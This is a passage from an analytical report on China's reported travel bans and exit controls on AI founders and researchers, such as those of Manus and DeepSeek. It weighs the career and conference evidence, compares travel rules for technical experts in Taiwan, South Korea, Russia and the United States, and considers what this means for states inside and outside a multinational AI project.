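That delay is the best evidence that the bans gave officials leverage over the deal. The sale had closed and the old shareholders had been paid. China could order the parties to undo it, but Meta was in California and Manus was in Singapore. Xiao and Ji were in Beijing, and the company could hardly become independent again without them. The August report adds that regulators had told Manus its operations would not suffer once the separation was finished. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), on the same story, also linked the plan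 to lift the ban to the cancellation of the sale. Chinese courts have used exit bans similarly against executives of companies that owe money.

But none of the sources described officials offering the founders their freedom in exchange for cooperation. A cautious official might also keep a ban in place until a case is completely closed, without intending to pressure anyone. And China had other ways to pressure the parties. Advertisers in China supplied about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024, and Tencent, which helped to buy Manus back, depends on the goodwill of Chinese regulators. The parties might well have reversed the sale even if Xiao and Ji had stayed in Singapore.

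The bans may also have been a warning to other founders. Many Chinese startups have moved to Singapore to distance themselves from China, and Chinese state media accused Manus of doing so to shed its Chinese origins and escape regulation. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reported that analysts thought the decision to block the acquisition could set a precedent. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that the handling of Manus could guide the regulation of other Chinese multinationals, especially in AI.

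Order No. 841, which the government published in July, gives ministries a power to use from September onwards. It contains no information about what they did in March, so it does not confirm the long-circulating claims about travel limits on AI researchers and founders, including the founders of Manus. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, took the lesson "leave while you still can" from the order and argued that it did confirm those claims.

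Officials' public statements fit poorly with the idea that the exit bans were a warning. In *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*, Deng quoted Li Chao, a Commission spokesperson: "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment". Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, argued that the prohibition was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. If the government had wanted the exit bans to frighten founders, it would also have had little reason to keep them unofficial, although the news was bound to spread in a small industry. And the outcome isn't very frightening, since the founders still run a company worth twice as much, with an office in Singapore.

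Leverage best explains the timing of the ban, which could easily have begun as a routine measure. Officials may have told the founders to stay for the review and then found it useful to keep them until Meta gave up the company. The ban would deter others whether or not anyone intended it to. That might even work against the government, because a founder in Singapore who has read about Xiao and Ji now has a good reason to turn down the next invitation to a meeting in Beijing.

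### How far the case applies to AI researchers

Lifting the bans would make little sense if their main purpose had been to keep the founders' knowledge in China. Xiao knew at least as much about building agents in September as in March, and Meta had had months to learn from Manus's staff and systems before it cut off the data connection in June. The outcome officials secured was a change of owner. The case is therefore quite different from the travel approval that Bloomberg described in May 2026, which was meant to stop expertise from leaking abroad. Bloomberg's sources said the approval plan wasn't necessarily connected with Manus.

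Xiao and Ji were also unusual in that they had founded the company, sold it to a foreign buyer and come under investigation for how they sold it. If regulators stopped an Alibaba engineer from taking a job in California, they would have no transaction to reverse. Ji does technical work, but Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so neither founder had secrets from training a frontier model.

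If the Financial Times' sources were right, the case at least shows that Chinese officials were willing to bar two AI founders from leaving China without any reported criminal charge, even though both had moved abroad and their company was registered in another country. Officials could do this only because Xiao and Ji went to China when the Commission summoned them. The reports don't explain why they went. Perhaps they expected an ordinary meeting, or had family, property or former colleagues in China and thought refusing would be worse.

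## What travel, publication and career records show

Researchers leave public records even if they never speak to a journalist. Papers list their authors, conference programs list presenters, and employers usually announce well-known hires. If exit controls keep many Chinese AI researchers at home, some of these records should eventually change. So far it's hard to see an effect, mostly because nobody collected the data for this purpose and the best studies end before the government reportedly began requiring approval for trips.

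### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

The most detailed record concerns DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, for the 223 names on the company's first five papers. Because papers list their authors' institutions, the catalogue shows roughly where someone has worked and when. It had institutions for 201 of the 223.

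Of those 201, 111 (55%) had only had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added two papers, which brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China.

These numbers are less precise than they look, because OpenAlex can combine people who share a name into one profile. Chinese names lose their characters and tones when written in Latin letters, so a chemist and a programmer can easily appear to have the same name. In the 2025 data, Liang Wenfeng seems to have moved between China and the United States several times, although his known career is at Zhejiang University and in Chinese finance. Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang seem to have moved to the United States and stayed there, yet both worked on all five DeepSeek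 papers. The authors' supposed American employers include Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel cell manufacturer.

In 2025, the core team was the 31 people who had worked on all five papers, and in 2026 it was the 31 who had worked on all seven. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so these must be the same people, unless the two counts treated names differently. Fourteen of them had no foreign affiliation in the 2025 data, but only ten had none a year later. OpenAlex probably attached other people's papers to at least four of them. That is much more likely than at least four of DeepSeek's most important researchers joining a foreign institution while the company was reportedly holding passports.

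Mistakes of this kind make careers look more international than they were. The opposite error also occurs, because someone who studied abroad without publishing anything appears never to have left China. "Over half" is a fair summary of both studies, but the figures are too imprecise for the decimal place to mean much.

### How many would have left anyway

Few of DeepSeek's authors were abroad even before the first reports of travel limits, though a researcher who has never worked abroad may still want to. When Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, 171 of the 201 authors were at Chinese institutions and 15 were at American ones. Some of those 15 were probably other people with the same names.

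The 2026 update also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. The sample included only people who had worked on a DeepSeek paper, so it was unlikely to include researchers who left China and stayed abroad. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many Chinese researchers who go abroad come back.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) instead tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Because the study sampled researchers in America, it mostly found people who stayed, whereas sampling in China turns up people who came home. Both results fit the idea that most leading researchers remain where they have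 settled. If so, exit controls on DeepSeek's staff would prevent only a few departures a year, and the missing departures would be hard to notice.

DeepSeek's April 2026 report on its V4 model marks contributors who have left the company, and TechNode (2026) counted ten among nearly 300. All 31 core researchers are among the listed contributors, so at least 21 of them were still at DeepSeek. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* gives the destinations of at least five key researchers who had left since the second half of 2025: Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai, all Chinese companies.

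None of the five people who left DeepSeek went abroad, but five is far too few to tell whether passport holding is the reason. If one in five leavers would normally go to a foreign employer, the chance that all five would choose Chinese firms is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If only one in ten would normally go abroad, the chance is 59%.

### Where leading Chinese researchers work

Fortune (2026), using figures from the data firm Zeki, reported that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nobody has published the same figures for DeepSeek and Alibaba from before and after the limits, so only individual cases are available. The best-known recent move was towards China. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, joined Tencent and became its chief AI scientist, according to Nikkei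 Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

Broader studies show that China's share of top researchers has grown quickly. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who traced more than 10,000 authors of NeurIPS 2025 papers. They found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. Ma and Yang attributed the change partly to jobs in China's AI industry and partly to tighter American visa rules.

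Exit controls can explain little of this trend, because researchers submitted their papers for NeurIPS 2025 in spring 2025, about a year before Bloomberg reported the approval requirement. The trend is also much older. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* counted 31 scientists in all fields who returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. A further rise in 2026 or 2027 would therefore be evidence that travel limits were working only if it was clearly faster than the old trend.

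### Who still presents abroad

At least one DeepSeek author apparently presented abroad after the passport story. At its annual meeting in Vienna in July 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics gave a best-paper award to DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), which is about processing long texts more efficiently. The first author, Yuan Jingyang, presented it there, according to an online article, *DeepSeek's Next-Gen Tech Leaked Early; Liang Wenfeng Wins ACL2025 Best Paper Award*. The conference's own entry for the paper confirms a poster in Vienna on 29 July but doesn't name the presenter.

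Yuan may not have been an ordinary employee, though. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists Yuan at both DeepSeek and Peking University, with a university email address. High-Flyer had reportedly collected the passports of some key staff, but a student working with the company might well have kept theirs.

The evidence for Alibaba is weaker. NeurIPS met in San Diego in December 2025, nine months after the first reports that officials were advising AI experts to avoid the United States. One of its best papers came from a group led by a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team. NeurIPS (2025) lists the paper's 13 authors in its fact sheet but not who presented it. Some of them worked at British and American universities, so the presenter may not have come from China. Nikkei Asia's reporter also saw a recruiting booth for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, but its staff could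 have come from either China or the United States.

About 24,500 people attended in San Diego. The organisers published totals for each site but did not break them down by country or employer. Nobody has published a count of DeepSeek or Alibaba staff at conferences outside China for the months after March 2025 or for those after May 2026. No named example like Yuan's has been reported for the later period.

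Low Chinese attendance at NeurIPS 2026, planned for Sydney in December, would not be clear evidence of travel limits, because a boycott could also explain it. According to The Wire China (2026), the organisers announced in March that they would not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions, then reversed the decision four days later and apologised. By then the China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. The association kept its position that it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists.

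### Liang Wenfeng and the Paris summit

The most famous absence is that of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Asia Business Daily repeated the Wall Street Journal's report that he had declined an invitation to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. On 11 February, the second day of the summit, the Chinese technology site TMTPost ran the headline *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025), but the article's text mentioned only an invitation. The Journal's account is probably right.

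If Liang Wenfeng did stay home from the Paris AI summit, he probably would have done so without any official advice. DeepSeek had released R1 three weeks earlier, many technology reporters wanted to interview him, and he turns down most invitations and avoids publicity even in China. To learn something from his refusal, we would need to know which foreign invitations he had accepted before DeepSeek became famous, and perhaps whether he sent a colleague to Paris.

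Other Chinese AI experts were at the summit, where Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2025) helped to organise an official side event on 11 February. So there was no general bar on Chinese participation, though officials could still have been especially worried about Liang.

### Separating exit controls from other causes

A drop in foreign trips or departures could have other causes. American visas are harder to get, and the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Sheehan and Zhuang noted that daily flights between China and the United States were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level. Some of the Chinese engineers they spoke to described American customs officers seizing and searching electronic devices. Stan reported that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers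 shares to keep them, which makes it expensive to resign.

A company may also keep its researchers away from conferences to hide their work from rivals. Some researchers may choose not to go because they have young children or a model to finish.

These explanations predict somewhat different patterns:

| Cause | Trips to places that need no visa | Talks at events inside China | Resignations to join foreign firms |
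|---|---|---|---|
| Refused visas | Little change | Little change | Fall |
| Better pay at home | Little change | Little change | Fall |
| Company secrecy | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| Personal choice | Gradual change | Could go either way | Gradual change |
| Pre-travel approval | Sudden fall for people on the list | Little change | Fall |

Singapore is a useful destination to study because it has admitted Chinese citizens without a visa for short visits since early 2024. If senior Alibaba researchers stopped going there but kept giving talks in Shanghai, neither visa requirements nor company secrecy would explain the change well.

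A before-and-after comparison also needs a group that the approval list mostly misses, such as Chinese university researchers who publish at the same conferences. For each paper, someone would record whether an author based in China presented it in person. The "before" period should end in December 2025, because Bloomberg's sources later dated the limits to the start of 2026. The estimate would then be:

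effect = (company share after − company share before) − (university share after − university share before)

Suppose that company authors presented 60% of their papers in person before the limits and 35% afterwards, while university authors went from 70% to 60%. The company share fell by 25 percentage points and the university share by 10, so the effect is a drop of 15 points. Visas, air fares and general nervousness would have affected both groups, and would account for 10 of the companies' 25 points. The other 15 would have to come from something particular to the companies. Comparing company authors' talks in Singapore with their talks in Shanghai would then help to separate the effect of travel approval from that of company secrecy.

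Many Chinese universities also restrict travel, but this matters only if their rules changed at the same time. NeurIPS 2026 should be left out because the boycott of the conference probably matters more to academics, who need papers to count towards promotion. Including it could make the effect on companies look too small.

Sample size is the larger obstacle. With 200 papers in each group and period, the margin of error on that 15-point effect would be about 13 points, so the study could barely detect it. Alibaba publishes enough papers for this, but DeepSeek doesn't. Conference organisers scan badges at the door, so they could supply the attendance data if they wanted to.

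### Recruitment and early departure

Bloomberg again suggested in September that ambitious engineers might leave China early, according to InternetUA. The German technology site heise made the same point in *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*. The prediction is reasonable, but no published data yet show that it has come true.

These records are unlikely to show any effect of the reported limits yet. A student who read the news in May 2026 and decided on a foreign doctorate would apply that winter, start in the autumn of 2027 and perhaps have a NeurIPS paper in 2028. People who leave for jobs could appear in the records sooner, but only if someone was tracking them.

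Older data suggest the opposite. AI Domain News (2026), citing an analysis by The Economist, reported that only 12% of Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China in 2019, but that the share had risen by 2025. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China in April 2026 that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. If young researchers were already rushing to leave China, there would probably be more of these applications, although American visa policy could easily hide such a rush.

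Chinese researchers abroad also show little sign of being afraid to go home. Nikkei Asia interviewed several Chinese students in the United States around the San Diego conference, well after the DeepSeek passport story. Their worries were about American politics. One, at Princeton, was considering a job at ByteDance because "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too". None of those quoted mentioned limits on leaving China. However, these were only a few people, interviewed before the government reportedly began requiring approval.

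Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who had left American posts for China so far that year. They came from all fields, and the most recent was a specialist in semiconductor quality control. An AI researcher with an offer from DeepSeek has more reason than these scientists to worry about travel limits.

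DeepSeek has kept recruiting despite the reported passport holding. The number of names on its papers grew by 133 between the two Hoover studies, and most of that growth came after the passport story. The total includes people who have since left, and some of the new authors may have joined before March 2025. But V4 alone had nearly 300 contributors, compared with 197 for V3 in December 2024. The company may still have lost candidates because of the passport holding, but author lists would not show them.

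China was already having trouble attracting foreign researchers. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). To recruit more, the government has introduced a visa for scientists and generous research grants. The reported approval list covers Chinese citizens, so foreign recruits may not face the same limits, but they might still hesitate to join a laboratory whose best researchers need permission to attend a conference.

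## How other governments limit the travel of technical experts

A researcher who turned down a Chinese laboratory because of its travel limits could face similar limits elsewhere. Taiwan and Russia require some privately employed experts to get permission before certain trips. The United States has a milder rule for people with security clearances, and South Korea mostly restricts specialists' next jobs. DIGITIMES's *From free flow to tight control* (2026), a commentary in a Taiwanese technology newspaper, grouped China's exit controls with Taiwan's investigation of 17 companies accused of recruiting engineers illegally, and with American export controls and research security rules. Those Taiwanese and American measures target employers, technology and research, but do not stop engineers from traveling.

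### Taiwan's approval rule for mainland China

In February 2021 Hestia Power, a Taiwanese chip design company partly owned by a state-backed research institute, unexpectedly shut down. Its key technology and staff moved to a company in Shanghai. DIGITIMES traced Taiwan's tighter rules to this case, which is consistent with the rules' focus on publicly funded work.

Taiwan requires people who work on "national core key technologies" in projects with enough government funding to get approval before they travel to mainland China, though not elsewhere. A 2022 amendment added the rule to Article 9 of the Cross-Strait Act, Taiwan's main law on dealings with China. The Taipei Times reported that the rule took effect on 28 April 2023 and also covers changing planes in mainland China. Employees of private companies and universities need approval too, and the requirement lasts for three years after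 they leave the job or the funding ends. The rule was still in Taiwan's national law database in January 2026.

Taiwan's funding rules cover research that involves a technology on the government's list and gets more than half of its budget from the government. A panel of at least five people reviews each project and invites its leader to attend. The leader and everyone who knows the technical secrets then go on a register at the immigration agency. The funding body must tell these people that they are on it, and the register form has columns for the start and end dates of each person's control period.

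The first version of the technology list had 22 items in fields such as defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security, according to *Investing In... 2026*, a guide for foreign investors (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026). A second batch added ten more. An engineer who designs chips on a large state grant might need approval under this rule, but one who trains language models with a private company's own money wouldn't, because the project fails the funding test.

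The approval itself is fairly restrictive. Under the Interior Ministry's permit rules, amended on 30 December 2025, a current employee can apply only for one of these reasons:

- to see a spouse or close relative who is registered as living on the mainland
- to deal with a serious illness or a recent death in the family
- to attend a meeting or exchange related to their work
- to attend an event for which their employer has chosen or cleared them
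- to pass through on the way to another country

A holiday in China is not a permitted reason for travel. The current rules allow visits to relatives up to the third degree, while an earlier official flow chart also allowed visits to those of the fourth degree, which includes first cousins. The engineer must apply at least seven working days before the trip and file a report within seven working days of returning. A panel from the Interior Ministry, the National Security Bureau, the Justice Ministry and other agencies decides whether to approve the application.

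Anyone who goes without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, roughly US$65,000 to US$320,000. The fine is important because the rule gives Taiwan's border officers no reason to stop an engineer flying to Tokyo, who can buy a ticket to Shanghai there.

The available compliance figures cover civil servants, who need approval under a neighbouring part of the same article. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, counted 55 senior officials who went to the mainland without permission between January 2013 and February 2024, and 263 lower-ranking ones between 2013 and 2023. These counts include only detected trips. The Control Yuan censured the cabinet for doing too little about the unauthorised travel.

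Taiwan has been tougher on leaks. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that four engineers received prison sentences in April 2026 for leaking secrets from the chipmaker TSMC, the first convictions under the island's 2022 law on core technologies. One of them, Chen Li-ming, got ten years. Chen had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, so a rule limiting travel to mainland China would not have prevented the leak. The government also pursues companies that hide Chinese ownership. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* reports 166 investigations and at least 36 convictions since 2020.

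In December 2025 the cabinet approved a draft that would extend the approval requirement to legislators and write into the statute the duty of lower-ranking civil servants to ask their agencies, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The extension applies to people in public office, so nothing would change for an AI researcher at a private company. In a major emergency, however, Article 9 allows the cabinet, with the legislature's consent, to restrict or forbid travel to the mainland for a set period by everyone in Taiwan, including private-sector researchers.

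### South Korea's designated specialists

South Korea has lost memory-chip and display engineers to Chinese companies for years, and has mainly tried to control where they work next. A 2022 law on high-tech strategic industries lets a company with a strategic technology ask the industry minister to designate the specialists who handle it. A committee under the prime minister considers the request before the minister makes a designation.

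Under Article 14, the company may then sign a contract with each specialist that bars them from moving to the same kind of business overseas for an agreed period. The contract can also require them to provide information about later jobs. In return, the government is supposed to help specialists build long careers in South Korea, and it can pay part of the cost.

The same article gives employers the unusual power to ask the ministry for a designated specialist's immigration records, which would normally show when the person left the country and came back. The records can be released with the specialist's consent, or without it if there is a serious concern that technology will leak abroad. An employer could use them to discover that someone who called in sick had spent three days abroad. This is weaker than travel reporting because the specialist doesn't need permission for the trip or have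 to report it, but more intrusive because the employer can get the records without the specialist's consent.

The law covers few AI researchers. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, lists the sectors with designated technologies as semiconductors, displays, batteries, biotechnology, robotics and defence. Robotics and defence were added in May 2025, according to *2026년 첨단산업 특성화대학 재정지원사업 계획(안)* (2025), a South Korean Ministry of Education plan for funding university courses in these fields. Neither document includes AI models, though someone who designs memory for AI chips could easily be covered. An older statute, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, protects a separate category called national core technologies.

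A specialist who breaks the contract faces a lawsuit. Courts were already enforcing ordinary agreements of this kind before the ministry had designated many people. In early 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK hynix engineer from working for the American chipmaker Micron until a two-year restriction ended. The penalty was 10 million won for each day of violation. The engineer had worked on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The engineer remained free to visit the United States.

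In South Korea, leaking a strategic technology for use abroad carries a minimum sentence of five years. The country can also bar defendants, suspects and people who owe large taxes from leaving. Its Immigration Act extends these ordinary exit bans to comparable people whose departure might harm the national interest, a ground somewhat similar to the national security one in China's 2012 exit law. But the Korean bans expire after a fixed period unless officials renew them, and the person can object to the justice minister or go to court.

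### Russian holders of state secrets

A 1996 Russian law on leaving and entering the country lets the state restrict travel to all foreign countries for people who have had access to its higher grades of state secret, if their employment contract provides for the restriction. The limit can last five years from the person's last contact with the secrets, and an interagency commission can extend it to ten. The law can cover engineers at private companies that do classified defence work, but it doesn't cover programmers who have never had a clearance.

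Russian border guards can stop anyone whose right to leave is restricted, and since December 2023 people under such restrictions have had to hand in their passports within five days. Practice may go further than the law. The Financial Times reported in April 2023, citing unnamed sources, that the security services had been taking passports from senior officials and state company executives, some of whom apparently had only low-level access to secrets. This is the same kind of evidence as the reports about DeepSeek and deserves about the same trust.

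People under a restriction can complain to the commission and then to a court. One of them, Petr Bartik, had worked for a Russian rocket design company and signed secrecy undertakings. After he resigned in 1996, he asked for a passport to visit his sick father in Germany, and the authorities refused until 2001. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his right to leave the country. The judges pointed out that someone who wanted to pass on secrets could do so without going abroad or even meeting anyone.

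That is a strong argument against a restriction meant only to protect information, and phones and encrypted messages have made it stronger. It is weaker against a restriction meant to stop an expert from joining a rival's team. The ruling also no longer helps Russians much, because Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and the court can't hear complaints about anything it has done since.

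Russian scientists also face pressure outside the exit law. In 2019 the science ministry told research institutes to report meetings with foreigners in advance and send at least two employees to each, but it withdrew the instructions a year later. Prosecutions have probably had more effect, because they may deter scientists from attending foreign conferences even when no official has forbidden the trip. In May 2024 a court sentenced Anatoly Maslov, a specialist in hypersonic flight at an institute in Siberia, to 14 years for treason. His colleagues had written in an open letter that the institute had checked the relevant papers and talks for secrets.

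Russia's treatment of software engineers is more encouraging. After the invasion of Ukraine, its digital development minister estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists, around a tenth of the total, had left in 2022. The government had broad powers at the border and an obvious motive to use them, but it mostly chose incentives for these workers, such as cheap mortgages, exemption from the draft and tax breaks for their employers. Perhaps officials feared that talk of a ban would prompt even more people to leave.

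### Clearances and passports in the United States

Staff at American AI companies can generally travel and take foreign jobs without asking the government. The main exception is people with security clearances, including some staff at private laboratories that do classified work for the Pentagon.

A 2017 directive from the US Director of National Intelligence, known as SEAD 3, covers private trips abroad by people with security clearances. It requires them to submit an itinerary and get approval, though it is usually described as a reporting rule. An agency can refuse if it thinks the trip poses an unacceptable risk. For most employees of defence contractors, the Pentagon has accepted a report as sufficient. Nobody checks for compliance at the airport, but someone who ignores the rule can lose the clearance, and probably the job with it.

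The US government can also refuse or revoke a citizen's passport if their activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld this power against Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was publicly exposing American agents. The wording isn't limited to spies, so the government could argue that it covers a researcher who trains a frontier model for a foreign rival. Joining a foreign AI company is quite different from exposing agents, though, and the argument might well fail if the researcher challenged it in court.

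Foreign nationals, who include many researchers at American laboratories, have less protection than citizens. Federal regulations allow officials to stop them from leaving the country if an enemy or potential enemy might make military use of their scientific or technical training. A person who is stopped can ask for a hearing.

The United States prevented Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, a private university, from leaving for five years. In 1950 the authorities took away his security clearance because they suspected him of having been a communist. When he tried to leave for China, they seized his papers and kept him in the country. They let him go in 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. Holding him delayed his work for China by five years, but without the original suspicion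 he might have stayed and kept working on American rockets.

Recent American proposals have targeted employment and technology rather than travel. In January 2025, two days after DeepSeek's success sent Nvidia's shares down, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to forbid Americans from advancing AI development in China. It would have barred American engineers from working at DeepSeek, but not from travelling to Hangzhou, where the company is based. Congress didn't pass it that year. Since 2022, the United States has also banned Americans from giving technical help to advanced chipmaking in China, but that ban doesn't stop them from leaving the country.

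### Withdrawing a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to an analysis that the legal publication Lawfare published in October. The order cut off users' access to the models, but the engineers who had built them could presumably still travel abroad.

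Restricting an AI model has some practical advantages over restricting people. The government deals with one company, which can comply by switching off a service and can switch it back on if the government changes its mind. The government can check compliance by trying to use the model. Restricting people requires somebody to decide which of several hundred employees matter, and lifting the restriction later can't undo the loss for a researcher who missed a job or a parent's funeral.

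But each measure leaves a gap that the other covers. After a model goes offline, its developers still know how they trained it and can build something similar for another employer. Keeping an engineer in the country doesn't stop foreigners from using a model that is already on the internet.

This may partly explain why the two governments have chosen differently. Anthropic keeps its models' weights on servers that it controls, so the American government can have access to them withdrawn. China cannot recall the weights that DeepSeek and Alibaba have already released, so much of what it can still protect is their researchers' unpublished knowledge. Still, China could require its companies to stop releasing weights, and it had reasons to watch its experts long before DeepSeek existed.

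American export law covers some technical knowledge. Explaining controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California. An engineer who carries controlled technical files to Singapore may need a licence for them. The rule applies to what the engineer shares, so the trip is legal if they share nothing controlled.

### Where the systems differ

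| Country | Who is covered | Destinations | What must exist first | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Staff who know the secrets of listed technologies | Mainland China | A project with mostly government funding | Fine of NT$2–10 million |
| South Korea | Specialists whom the ministry designates | No limit on trips; contracts can rule out competing jobs overseas | A company's request, then a contract | Lawsuit; prison for leaking technology |
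| Russia | People with access to higher grades of secret | All foreign countries | Access to secrets and a contract clause | Stop at the border |
| United States | People with security clearances | All foreign countries | A clearance | Loss of the clearance |

The destinations a government restricts show what it fears. Taiwan is worried about China, so its engineers can attend a conference in Singapore or take a job in California without approval. A limit on all foreign travel restricts researchers much more. It is also harder to evade, because they can't go to a permitted country and fly on to a restricted one.

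In all four systems, the ordinary rules depend on a formal tie to the state or an employer, such as a grant, a clearance or a signed contract. Chinese law on secrecy-bearing staff works much the same way. The approval list that Bloomberg's sources described would be different, because a talented engineer could be on it without having taken public money or seen a classified document. The nearest American equivalent is the rule on foreigners' technical training, which also depends on what a person knows.

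Countries differ in how freely people consent to these limits. An American who applies for a clearance learns about the travel rules beforehand and can choose other work. Russian law likewise requires a clause in the contract, though a graduate who signs at 23 may not think much about where they'll want to live at 35. Taiwan's engineers choose to join a publicly funded project, but the government can add their technology to the list later. Funding agencies must then review projects, including those whose funding ended within the previous three years, so a person can come under the rule after the work is over. A Korean specialist can in principle refuse to sign, but refusing is probably unwise when their employer has just asked the government to designate them.

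Taiwanese applicants can challenge a refusal in the administrative courts, and the Russian, Korean and American systems also allow some form of court challenge. That right is much less useful in Russia, where few judges are likely to overrule the security services, than in the United States, where a judge might overrule the State Department. People can challenge only the decisions they know about, and Taiwan's system is the fairest in that respect because people on its register receive written notice and an end date.

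The comparison is unavoidably biased because it sets anonymous reports about Chinese practice beside other countries' published rules. China's published rules for people with access to secrets look quite similar to Russia's. Other governments may also quietly put pressure on researchers without using any statute. An American laboratory with large defence contracts would probably listen if an official asked it to keep a particular scientist away from Beijing.

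Governments other than China's have also limited the travel of privately employed experts. Taiwan restricts travel to mainland China by experts whose work is state-funded. Russia can restrict travel to any country by experts who have had access to state secrets and signed contracts accepting such limits. The United States places lighter limits on employees with security clearances, and South Korea has so far preferred to restrict which jobs experts can take. None of these governments' ordinary rules would require AI researchers to get permission for a holiday abroad merely because they were very good at training models. During the Korean War, however, the United States kept one foreign scientist from leaving, largely because it expected his knowledge to help an enemy build weapons.

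## What the evidence implies for states inside and outside a joint project

When a joint project closes private laboratories, some of their researchers could take their skills to a non-member state. China's reported travel limits are an obvious example to consider in asking whether anyone would stop them from leaving, but people can cite the limits for three different claims: that a state can confine researchers, that it will do so for its own advantage, and that it would do so to uphold an international agreement.

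### Ability, self-interest and upholding an agreement

The evidence from China is strongest on a state's ability to stop people from leaving. Chinese courts and police have done this to thousands of people, and the 2012 exit law lets a central ministry ban someone who has broken no rule. If the reports about Manus are right, officials have also used exit bans on AI founders. It is less clear that China could keep several hundred researchers in the country for years, since no published record yet shows that fewer researchers are leaving.

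Other states might find it harder to stop researchers from leaving. A researcher in Lyon can usually drive to Geneva without showing a passport. The United States has no passport control for departing travellers, although airlines send the government their passenger lists. Both systems could change, but border checks take time to set up, and researchers would be most likely to leave in the first year or two.

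There is also fairly good evidence that China will confine researchers for its own advantage. Nearly all the sources are anonymous, but several newsrooms have heard similar accounts, and the reported purpose of the restrictions was to keep valuable technology from a rival.

On whether a state would confine researchers to uphold an agreement, China's conduct tells us almost nothing. No agreement was in force, and Chinese officials were protecting their own country's technology. The incentives under an agreement are different. A state acting alone has reason to confine a researcher when

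value to the state of keeping the knowledge at home > cost of confinement

The cost includes lawsuits, resentful colleagues and recruits who stay away. A member state of a joint project has reason to do it when

its own share of the harm avoided + penalty from other members for letting the person go > cost of confinement

Suppose that a researcher's move to a non-member would harm each of ten members, including the home state, by 10 units, and that confining the researcher would harm the home state by 15. The members as a group would want the researcher to stay, because the move would harm them by 100 units in total. But confinement would harm the home state by 5 units more than the move would, so it would let the researcher go unless the other members threatened a penalty of more than 5.

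China's record is relevant here only to how easily a government can restrict researchers' travel. A government that already has a list of important researchers and a border database can add a name with little effort, whatever its reason.

United Nations sanctions are better evidence about upholding agreements. In 2006 the Security Council required all states to stop their nationals from giving North Korea technical training or advice for its weapons programmes. In 2008 it required states to refuse entry to several named people connected with Iran's nuclear programme. Governments have thus accepted international duties to restrict experts' work and travel. But these measures relied on criminal law and on destination countries refusing entry, and didn't require a state to stop its own citizens from leaving. A joint project couldn't rely on the destination country to refuse entry, because that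 country would be a non-member that wanted the researcher to come.

### A non-member that keeps its researchers

A non-member state with good laboratories would have reason to fear that it could lose its best researchers to a joint project within months. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one international body with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. They expected it to attract leading researchers from around the world with money, prestige and computing power that nobody else had.

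A state outside the joint project would probably respond much as China reportedly has, with a travel approval list and perhaps limits on families. The same list would work against a rival that is also outside the project. Since the government would have made no promises to other states, it would have to justify the controls only at home.

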